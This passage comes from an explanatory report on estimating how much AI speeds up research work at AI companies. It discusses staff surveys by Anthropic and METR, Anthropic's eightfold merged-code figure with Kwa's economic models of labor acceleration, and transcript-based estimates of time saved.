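With C fixed at 1, research can go at most 2.2 times as fast, even if staff work infinitely fast. The progress multiplier is 1.47 for L = 4 and never exceeds about 1.8, so no increase in labor can double progress. Formulas between this one and Greenblatt's can put the doubling near L = 40. Greenblatt thinks reality is closer to his formula, but he warns that his formula may not hold once labor grows more than about thirtyfold. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about how soon a shortage of computing power makes extra labor useless, but outsiders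 can't tell without Anthropic's formula.

Greenblatt also suggests that Anthropic may have meant that progress would double when staff answered about 40 to the same loosely worded question, not when the true acceleration reached 40. If respondents overstate their gains, the true labor acceleration at that point could be much smaller. There would then be less disagreement about how progress works, but the survey's 4× could not be used as the labor figure in any of these formulas.

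Greenblatt objects to another of Anthropic's arguments. The company pointed out that any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier, weaker models, so faster progress up to that point would not show that Mythos Preview itself had crossed the threshold. Greenblatt calls this backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up progress a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

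Greenblatt considers surveys one of the best available ways to estimate labor acceleration and wants Anthropic to keep using them. He asks the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if the survey was low-effort. He also wants to know what figure Anthropic's leaders would give for a clearly defined measure.

For his ideal survey, Greenblatt would choose employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even though they would not be a representative sample. They would be less likely to confuse the speed of a task with the value of their work. But they may also have firm views on how fast AI is advancing, which could influence their estimates. He would prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys and ask the same questions at every AI company.

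## METR's 2026 survey: one group of workers, several questions

Anthropic changed both the respondents and the wording between its surveys, so the results can't show how much the wording matters. Between February and April 2026, METR asked the same 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and, in three different ways, how much more valuable it made their work. In May, METR reported a median answer of 3x for speed and medians between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions.

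### Who answered

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI for programming for 19 months, and using AI agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR found most of the respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70 percent of the respondents an average of $200 each.

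Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey may have thought about the topic more than most, or have unusual views on it. Its own staff and their contacts responded far more often, but they are more likely to know METR's earlier findings. The answers therefore can't represent technical workers in general. Comparing answers across questions is more reliable, because the same people answered all of them.

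### Three answers to nearly the same question

For the speed question, METR wanted to know how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. For the other three, it defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces their wording:

- One question was how many months people would have needed without AI to "deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month".
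- Another was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.
- The third was "What fraction of the value you currently deliver" would still be possible without AI tools.

| Value question | Answer from someone whose work is worth twice as much with AI | Typical gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| Months needed | 2 months | About 2x |
| Copies needed | 2, or more if the copies lose time coordinating | About 2x |
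| Fraction of value | One half | 1.4x to 1.6x |

The last row has a range because METR's lowest reported median is 1.4x, while the Financial Times reports an average of 1.6x for the fraction question. The two may have averaged the answers differently.

METR had expected higher answers for speed than for value, because people use AI for extra tasks that aren't worth much. The same note (METR, 2026) includes a more extreme version of the software engineer example, in which a document takes an hour with or without AI, and AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. If the engineer spends four hours a day on each, AI raises daily output from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each. The new output would have taken 24 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, a speed factor of 3. Under the same square-root rule, the day's value rises by a factor of only 2.24.

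METR was surprised that the survey didn't show a larger gap between speed and value. It gives the example of someone who spends 10 percent of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and gets no speedup the rest of the time. The speed factor for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if the website is worth very little. Perhaps few respondents take on such projects, or they ignored them when answering the speed question. They may also have found value hard to judge and relied on their sense of speed instead.

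The difference between the months and fraction questions is more puzzling, because METR intended one answer to be roughly the reciprocal of the other. Someone who would need two months to match last month's work should say they could produce half its value in one month. But answers to the fraction question implied a noticeably smaller gain than answers to the months question.

Diminishing returns could explain this. Without AI, people would presumably do their most important work first. Suppose the first month produced 70 percent of the value and the second month the remaining 30. People would then be correct to say both that the same work would take two months without AI, a gain of 2x, and that one month without AI would produce 70 percent of the value, a gain of 1.43x. METR doesn't offer this explanation, and the difference may instead come from how the questions were worded. People may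 find it easier to say that the same work would take two months than to admit that half their value depends on a tool.

METR expected the copies question to produce larger answers than the months question, because several people working in parallel have to coordinate. It found no clear sign of this, so respondents may not have thought much about the difference. A company that surveyed only these people could have reported a gain of 1.4x, 2x or 3x, depending on which question it chose.

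### Estimates for 2025 and 2027

METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents thought the multiplier had grown by about half in a year and expected it to grow by another quarter in the next.

The same people answered the same question about all three dates, which makes this a better comparison than one between Anthropic's surveys. But respondents had to answer for 2025 from memory, as they did for the year-earlier figures in Anthropic's August 2025 survey. The rise from 1.3x to 2x is plausible, since the average respondent had started using agents only about seven months earlier. The rise could also reflect a general belief that AI is improving quickly.

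METR notes that the 1.3x figure for 2025 roughly matches how much the developers in its early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up. Those developers were actually slower with AI, so the match suggests only that the two groups had similar beliefs, possibly wrong in both cases.

### What the consistency checks could detect

METR used the overlapping questions to look for careless or contradictory answers. It assigned points for each problem and removed the 10 of 359 respondents who had more than five. For example, a person received one point if their answers about months and copies differed by a factor of three, and a second point if the answers differed by a factor of ten. Someone who reported a large gain in speed but a large loss in value received six points, enough for removal.

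The 3 percent removal rate understates how inconsistent the answers were. About two thirds of respondents had at least one problem, and a person could remain in the sample even if their answers about months and copies differed tenfold. METR found that most of its main results did not depend on where it set the limit, though the median for speed could change. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated.

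A moderate correlation is about what one would expect, since the questions measure slightly different things. Respondents could also guess that METR would compare their answers, and adjust them to agree. The more serious limitation is that consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who believes that AI doubles their output can answer "two months", "two copies" and "one half" without having checked whether it does.

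John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times applied the questions to his own work. He thought that without AI, a month's work would have taken perhaps an extra week, or he could have produced 80 percent of its value in the same time. Both answers imply a gain of about 1.25x. But he thought only three of the five extra days had been critical to the quality of his work, and that readers might not have missed what he did in the other two. Counting only those three days, and assuming 20 working days in a month, the gain is 1.15x.

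### METR's own staff and the largest answers

Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups tended to report larger gains in value. People who spent less time coding reported smaller ones, according to the Financial Times. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group.

METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff have lowered their estimates, making them more accurate, because they know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the early-2025 trial. But they could have lowered them too far. Their work may also suit AI less well, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

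Some of them clearly did have suitable tasks. METR (2026) examined the Claude Code transcripts of seven technical staff from January 2026 and estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on the work they did with it, but warned that their overall productivity had risen much less. Another possible explanation is that METR's employees responded at a much higher rate than the people it emailed. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer the email, the outside answers would be too high even if METR's staff had no special insight.

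METR also examined the seven people who reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work that two of them had done with AI, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions of what AI agents could do seemed implausible. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

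These cases are a reason to distrust very large answers, although METR acknowledges that the researchers' own biases could easily affect such a review. They are much weaker evidence about the typical respondent. Even if all seven people had gained nothing from AI, correcting their answers would barely change the median of 349 answers. METR considers a typical gain of the reported size possible, but thinks people might have given lower figures if they had spent longer on the questions.

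### What people would give up to keep AI

If AI really doubles the value of people's work, they should be willing to pay a lot for it. The median respondent claimed to be willing to give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For a freelancer whose income is proportional to the value of their work, losing a gain of u would cut income by the fraction

1 − 1/u.

That is 29 percent for a gain of 1.4x and 50 percent for a gain of 2x. The survey answer therefore matches the lower end of METR's range, but this could easily be a coincidence. An employee would normally receive the same salary during a month without AI, and the loss of the extra output would fall mainly on the employer. Employees might still pay to avoid tedious work or falling behind their colleagues.

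The data were also poor. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 guess each person's base pay from their employer and location, and checked only some of the guesses. Some respondents offered more than their entire estimated wage. The developers who refused to join METR's late-2025 trial faced a real choice, but some may have refused simply because they found working with AI more pleasant.

METR suggests taking AI access away from some randomly chosen participants for a month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully. It also suggests asking what access is worth to the employer and, as a benchmark, how much people would give up to keep other tools. If people would give up just as much to keep their calendar software, the 29 percent would be weak evidence that AI doubles the value of their work.

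### Advice for AI companies

METR recommends that AI companies ask staff about value instead of speed. The survey supports this only in that people answered the two questions differently. It doesn't show that the answers about value are more accurate, because METR had no independent measure of what anyone's work was worth. METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, its own early-2025 trial, which tested speed. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, with weaker tools, so the difference can't be used to correct survey answers.

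Value is also harder to think about than speed. Sarah O'Connor, Burn-Murdoch's co-author, argues in the Financial Times that people inside a company often can't see the value of their own work, because it depends on what colleagues do with it. She cites the software company Faros, which looked at data on 22,000 developers and found that they were producing more code, but reviewing and testing took longer and failures had tripled compared with periods of low AI use. A developer could therefore sincerely report a large gain in value while colleagues spend the saved time on repairs.

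METR's second recommendation is to ask managers or productivity researchers how much a company's employees gain, which might help with this. Managers see the work of several people and decide what to spend on AI. METR expects them to give less biased answers but hasn't tested this. Its survey included founders and managers, but the value questions were about their own work.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Measured productivity gains lagged behind those the executives perceived, according to a column on the results published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Managers at an AI developer may be better informed, since most of the surveyed executives' firms made only shallow use of AI. Platformer reports that managers and workers can disagree about whether AI makes people more productive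 at all. A company could ask both about the same team, which would reveal any disagreement but not who was right.

The case for asking productivity researchers has a similar gap. METR's employees probably know this research best of all the respondents, and they gave the lowest answers. A company that surveyed such experts might well get a lower figure, but METR can't yet tell whether its staff are better judges or just more cautious.

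METR also advises using a large enough sample. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. More respondents would reduce the influence of a few unusual answers, but would not correct an error that respondents share. METR would also shorten its own questionnaire, because many participants complained of fatigue.

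METR wants to run a similar survey inside major AI companies and to question the same people again later. If every company used the same questionnaire, differences in wording could not explain why one reported a larger gain than another. Surveying the same people again in 2027 would show whether those who forecast a 2.5x gain then reported one. If they did, they would have predicted their later beliefs well, but METR would still need other evidence to find out whether AI had made their work 2.5 times as valuable.

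## Anthropic's count of merged code: eight times as much per engineer

Anthropic also tracks output through records of its shared codebase, which don't depend on what staff believe about AI. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per person as they had before coding agents, and that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the piece, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that AI progress will speed up in the coming years. The code count supports his prediction only to the extent that the extra code comes with extra research.

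### How Anthropic builds the count

The eightfold figure refers to lines of code merged per active contributor per day. An active contributor is anyone who has merged code in the previous twelve months. Someone who merged only one change in that period therefore counts, as does a new hire who has just merged their first.

Anthropic caps the length of each change at the 99th percentile, so any longer change is counted as that length. Without the cap, one person who copied in a huge outside library could outweigh hundreds of colleagues. The cap does not limit how many changes of ordinary length a person can merge, and agents make it easy to merge many.

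Anthropic writes that the "typical engineer" merges eight times as much code, but according to Kwa the figure compares averages and doesn't measure the change for the median contributor. If nine engineers out of ten triple their output and the tenth merges 53 times as much as before, the average rises eightfold even though the typical engineer's output has only tripled.

The baseline also varies within Anthropic's report. The introduction compares the present with 2021 to 2025. A later passage describes output per engineer as constant from 2021 to 2024 and compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 alone. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024, and a news article, *RSI Is the New AGI*, gives the first quarter of 2023. If output was flat until the end of 2024, the three baselines that exclude 2025 are nearly the same. Including 2025 makes a small difference because output had begun to climb. For example,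 if output in 2025 averaged 1.6 times the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.12 times that level, and an eightfold increase since 2024 would be a 7.1-fold increase relative to 2021 to 2025.

Anthropic also published the figure before the quarter ended. Kwa calculates that if output kept growing at the same rate, it would have passed ten times the baseline by the end of June.

The 80 percent figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's tracing has gaps, and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

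A similar gap already existed in October 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put Claude's share at about half of merged lines, but closer to 90 percent if one-off scripts counted. Researchers often write a script for one experiment and never merge it. Both of Anthropic's headline figures leave out such code, so they describe the company's lasting software better than its day-to-day experiments.

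### Lines of code and the share that AI writes

Neither figure measures how much faster the work gets done. The AI-written share can be high even if output hasn't risen. If an engineer who used to type 100 lines a day now has Claude write 90 of them, the share is 90 percent and output is still 100 lines. If the engineer still types 100 lines and Claude adds 900, the share is also 90 percent, but output has risen tenfold. The share also depends on what counts as AI-written. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70 to 90 percent, which could include lines that a person typed during a session.

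Claude could also write a high share of the code while playing a much smaller role in research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The line count at least measures output, but Anthropic warns that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. Code volume has also grown elsewhere. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Part of that increase may come from new users, but programmers are very unlikely to have become fourteen times as useful in a year.

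The measured increase in output depends on the unit counted. Anthropic's engineers merged 67 percent more pull requests per day as they adopted Claude Code, while lines of code per person had reached 2.5 times the baseline by the end of 2025. If the two figures covered the same months, the average pull request would have become about 1.5 times as long (2.5/1.67). Longer pull requests may contain more useful work or just more text. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed contributions to OpenAI's Codex repository, cautions that longer or more complex contributions aren't necessarily more valuable.

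The extra code might be of lower quality. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff don't fully agree, but many of them think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) tested this with the company's records in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), they compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often staff later deleted or reverted it.

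That is good evidence that agents' code doesn't fail more often, but weaker evidence that the code is useful, since a dashboard that nobody opens may also stay in the codebase for years. People may also know less about what the codebase contains. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the code for Claude Code itself, and that no one on the team has a complete mental picture of it.

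More code also has to get through review. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports the same problem in data from 718 firms. Agents raised coding productivity, but software output didn't rise in proportion, because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic counts code only after it is merged, so changes stuck in review don't inflate the eightfold figure, but the count leaves out the extra hours reviewers spend.

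### Kwa's estimate of research output

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate the serial labor acceleration of Anthropic's researchers. He starts by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that AI helps only with coding. His first model is a standard one in economics, called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and other work includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If the amount of code grows by a factor M and the amount of other work stays the same, then

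labor acceleration = M^β.

With M = 8 and half of the time spent coding, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. It rises less than the amount of code because each extra line adds less without more thinking to go with it.

The half is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The labor acceleration would be 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent.

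The model also makes a specific assumption about how easily code can replace other work. A researcher who can quickly program ten versions of an experiment may need less time to decide which one to run. In other cases, more code is useless until someone has an idea worth testing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one kind of work easily replaces another and equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas model.

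Kwa finds that this elasticity hardly affects the result, because the total amount of code is already known:

growth in code = speed factor for coding × growth in time spent coding.

If code easily replaces other work, researchers will spend most of their day coding once AI makes it faster, so they need to code only about five times as fast to produce eight times as much. If code replaces other work poorly, they will cut back on coding and use the time for whatever is holding them up, so they must code more than twenty times as fast to produce eight times as much. The extra code is very useful in the first case and less useful in the second, but the much larger speedup in the second case frees many hours for other work, so the effects nearly cancel.

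| Elasticity of substitution | Speed factor for coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa considers the first row implausible because he doesn't believe Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5 percent of their time coding. The close agreement between the other rows is partly luck. The effects cancel best when code has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the constant e), and 8 is close to that.

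Kwa prefers a count of total code to a measure of coding speed because the total gives some information about how useful the extra code is. People presumably spend more time coding when the results are worth it. If he knew only that researchers coded eight times as fast, he would still need to know how useful the extra code was.

### High-stakes and low-stakes code

AI probably speeds up a throwaway plotting script more than the code that runs a large training job. Kwa's second version therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, which are poor substitutes for each other. He assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, so if AI makes people eight times as fast at low-stakes code, it makes them twice as fast at high-stakes code.

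| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speed factor, low-stakes | Speed factor, high-stakes | Labor acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

The estimate falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7, because much of the eightfold growth now consists of low-stakes lines of code. Kwa rules out shares below 30 percent because they would require speedups even larger than 45-fold. Kwa also rules out shares above 90 percent, because researchers at a leading AI company spend time reviewing code and preparing large experiments.

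This version has a small inconsistency. Kwa assumes that researchers divided their coding time optimally before AI, but the weights in his formula are consistent with that only if they split it equally. Choosing weights that fit the assumed division gives a range of about 2.4 to 2.8, so the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

The cube root matters more. If AI didn't speed up high-stakes code at all, and researchers had split their coding time equally between high-stakes and low-stakes code, the labor acceleration would be only about 1.8. But low-stakes coding would then have to be 64 times as fast to account for all the code. Kwa doubts that the gains are this uneven, partly because Anthropic's staff now write so little code of any kind by hand.

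### Longer code for the same function

All these estimates assume that a line of code does as much as it did before AI. Agents may write more lines to do the same thing, for instance by adding comments, checking for errors that can't occur or repeating code that a person would have reused.

Kwa looked for evidence in METR's early-2025 trial. Among the ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI, completed pull requests added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95 percent interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls this central estimate sketchy. The trial's main report gives a 47 percent increase, but that figure measures lines per forecast hour.

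Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code of the old kind. The first formula then gives 4.4^0.5, or about 2.1. The result also depends a little more on how easily code replaces other work, ranging from about 2.0 to 2.2 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. In the version with two kinds of code, Kwa gets 1.84 to 2.08. The first formula gives 2.6 and 1.8 at the ends of the trial's interval.

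This correction alone is enough to bring the estimate down to about 2, but it is very uncertain. The developers in the trial used models from early 2025 on old open-source projects. Some of their extra lines may have been tests or documentation that they would otherwise have skipped, in which case dividing by 1.83 removes real work.

Kwa doubts that longer code inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Lines per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and he has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones. If so, the growth from 2.5 to 8 times mostly reflects added functionality.

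He isn't confident about this, because the speedup itself could make code longer. When agents write more code than anyone has time to read, nobody tells them to shorten it.

### Code of little use and badly spent time

Some of the new code is for tasks that hardly matter, which people take on once they take less effort. Kwa's formulas partly account for this, since each additional line is worth less than the one before. He would lower his estimate further only if people write more of this code than the formulas predict.

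If half of the eightfold output is worth only a tenth as much per line as the rest, the total is equivalent to 4.4 times the old output. That gives a labor acceleration of 2.1, about the same as the result of correcting for longer code. Applying both corrections leaves 2.4 times the old output and a labor acceleration of about 1.5.

Code can also be valuable without advancing research. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such work benefits customers but doesn't speed up the development of the next model. Anthropic's count combines research code with code for products such as Claude Code, and Kwa accepts that research would speed up less if the gains were concentrated in non-research jobs.

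Some evidence counts against such a concentration. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that in August 2026, agents that staff had started themselves worked six times as many hours as employees across the company, and 19 times as many in its research organisation. But an agent may produce very little in an hour.

Kwa's method also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. He infers that extra code must be useful because people choose to produce it. But they may produce it because working with agents is fun, or because everyone around them does. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI that was slowing them down, although Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience, which isn't a problem at Anthropic.

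If research needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time on each, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code worth writing. Kwa concludes from the eightfold increase that the proportions can't be so rigid. A sceptic who is sure they are rigid would conclude instead that most of the new code is wasted, and the count is compatible with either view.

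### Who counts as a contributor

The average can change even if the engineers merge the same amount of code. At a company with 100 engineers who each merge 100 lines a day and 100 occasional contributors who each merge five, the average is 52.5 lines. If the occasional contributors stop and are no longer counted, it rises to 100. If instead another 100 people from sales or finance start using agents and each merge five lines a day, it falls to about 37.

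Kwa thinks the second kind of change is more likely at Anthropic, so the eightfold figure may be too low for engineers. Anthropic also tripled in size within a year, and the share of junior people among its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent between March 2025 and June 2026. More experienced staff might have merged more code even without AI, or less if they spend more time planning.

Following the same people over time avoids most of this problem. Wilmers and colleagues studied 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not. They dated adoption to the first month in which someone used agents at least five times, and compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among engineers who hadn't yet adopted. This controls for lasting differences between people and for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. The amount of code people added rose considerably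 after adoption.

The researchers point out that people didn't adopt agents at random times. An engineer might start using them on joining a project that needs a lot of new code, and would have written more anyway. The comparison therefore supports the claim that agents increase code per person, but not a precise figure for how much.

### Disagreement within METR

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with other work. For example, if researchers were 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, the first formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.83. The median answer of 4 in Anthropic's March poll suggests that AI does help somewhat with other work, though Kwa discounts that answer because it is self-reported.

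Others at METR disagree with Kwa's note. Nate Rush, who co-led the early-2025 trial, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. With that increase, the first formula gives a labor acceleration of only 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

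Their disagreement is largely about quantities that Anthropic could measure. It could find out how much longer code has become by taking samples of merged code from 2024 and 2026 and having a model remove every line that the code doesn't need to work. Separate counts for research and product teams would show where the growth happened, and medians would show whether a few people account for most of it. Records of how researchers spend their time would help to estimate how easily code replaces other work. If researchers spend about as much time coding as before, the elasticity of substitution is close to 1.

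The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI may be the hardest quantity to recover. Even with no correction for longer or less useful code, Kwa's result is above 2 only if that share was more than a third. If the eightfold increase is divided by 1.83 to correct for this, the share has to be more than about 47 percent. Anthropic would have to reconstruct it from old calendars and code records, or ask people to remember how they worked in 2024.

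## Estimating time saved from transcripts of AI use

Counts of merged code measure how much people produced, but not how long the same work would have taken without AI. A language model can estimate this from transcripts, the records of what users asked for and what the AI did. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used this method for Anthropic and estimated that Claude cut the time for a typical task by 80 percent. METR used a similar method to estimate that its staff did their Claude Code work in January 2026 about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI.

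### From a transcript to a speed factor

Both studies calculate a speed factor for the work in the transcripts, using a model's estimate of how long that work would have taken without AI. Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven technical staff.

Tamkin and McCrory gave each conversation to Claude and asked it how many hours "a competent professional" with the right skills, background information and tools would need for the tasks in it. They didn't ask whether Claude had done the tasks well.

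METR tried to count only successful work. It had GPT-4o summarise what the agent did in each transcript while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. METR instructed it to exclude failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and repairs to trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

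The judge counted a request as successful if the user moved on without complaint. A stricter rule could change the result a lot. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users with at least intermediate expertise in the task succeeded at least partly in 91 to 92 percent of sessions. Only 28 to 33 percent of their sessions met the strictest standard, which required full success and firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

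Tamkin and McCrory again used Claude to estimate the time with AI, this time by judging how many minutes the user had spent reading, thinking and typing. METR instead used message times, dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed something. Someone who wrote to one agent at 10:02, to another at 10:07 and to the first again at 10:31 would count as having worked for 20 minutes.

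METR added up each person's hours with and without AI for each day. Tamkin and McCrory took the median estimate for each kind of task and gave common tasks more weight. They used medians because Claude sometimes estimated that a programming task would take a person years.

### Checks on the time estimates

Tamkin and McCrory tried different wordings of their question on 1,800 conversations, and the resulting estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. *AgentTime* (2026) describes a similar test, in which replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed two newer models' estimates by only about 3 percent. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

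To test how accurately Claude estimates task times, Tamkin and McCrory gave it only the titles and descriptions of 1,000 open-source software tasks with recorded completion times. Its estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale. Doubling all of Claude's estimates would double every speed factor without changing the correlation.

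METR compared its judge's estimates with 34 estimates by staff, 26 of them from people looking at their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were higher. Nobody had timed this work without AI, so the comparison measures only how well the judge agrees with people's guesses.

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three models estimate how long each would have taken by hand. The models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but their estimates differed in scale. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. One model might therefore estimate that a day's output would have taken 10 hours of unaided work, and another 25.

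### From an 80 percent saving to a 17 percent gain

Cutting the time a task takes by 80 percent speeds it up by a factor of 5. Estimated time savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

Tamkin and McCrory used these savings to project the effect on the whole US economy if everyone adopted the AI of the time. METR restates their calculation in its May 2026 note. People regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of all work, weighted by wages. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, as in Kwa's first model, output rises by a factor of 5^0.11. The logarithm of this factor, which is close to the percentage gain when the gain is small, is

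0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177.

METR puts the gain at about 17 percent. Tamkin and McCrory report a gain of 1.8 percent a year, assuming that adoption takes ten years. If people needed all their tasks in fixed proportions, as in one of Cunningham's cases, the gain would be only about 10 percent.

METR thinks 17 percent is probably too high for another reason. The 11 percent consists of broad categories of work, such as preparing memos and reports, while the fivefold speedup comes from particular requests within them. Suppose Claude makes people five times as fast at tasks that used to take a fifth of the time in each category, and doesn't help with the rest. If people keep the same mix of tasks, each category speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.8 + 0.2/5), or 1.19. The gain for the economy is then 0.11 × ln(1.19), or about 2 percent. The conversations can't show the true share, because they don't include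 the work that people did without Claude.

Neither figure is an estimate for an AI company, where staff use AI for far more than 11 percent of their work.

### Seven people at METR

METR's transcripts come from its own technical staff, so they are closer to AI research. The table gives METR's central estimate for each person. The wider range of 1.5 to 13 allows for chance variation between days.

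| Staff member | Speed factor on Claude Code work | Average number of main agents at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.32 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.52 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.40 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.19 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.3 |

Taken literally, the figures for A imply about 130 hours of unaided work per active day, or more than three ordinary working weeks. A wrote detailed plans, let agents run, sometimes for three hours or more, and started other sessions while they ran. In the most extreme session, A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes (about 13 hours) by hand, which gave a speed factor of 196, but few people would spend that long on such a comparison unless they badly needed it.

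### Why the figures run high

METR treats each person's speed factor as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, both for work done with Claude Code and for all work. One reason is that people use AI on tasks where they expect it to help. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude at a speed factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI doesn't help. The day's work took 8 hours and would have taken 20 without AI, so the speed factor for the day is 2.5.

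The mix of tasks in transcripts can differ from the mix in the work as a whole. Data analysis made up 48.1 percent of scientists' Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic estimated that it takes only 27.6 percent of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Researchers could weight each kind of task by its share of working time, but the transcripts would still contain the particular analyses that people chose because they suited AI best.

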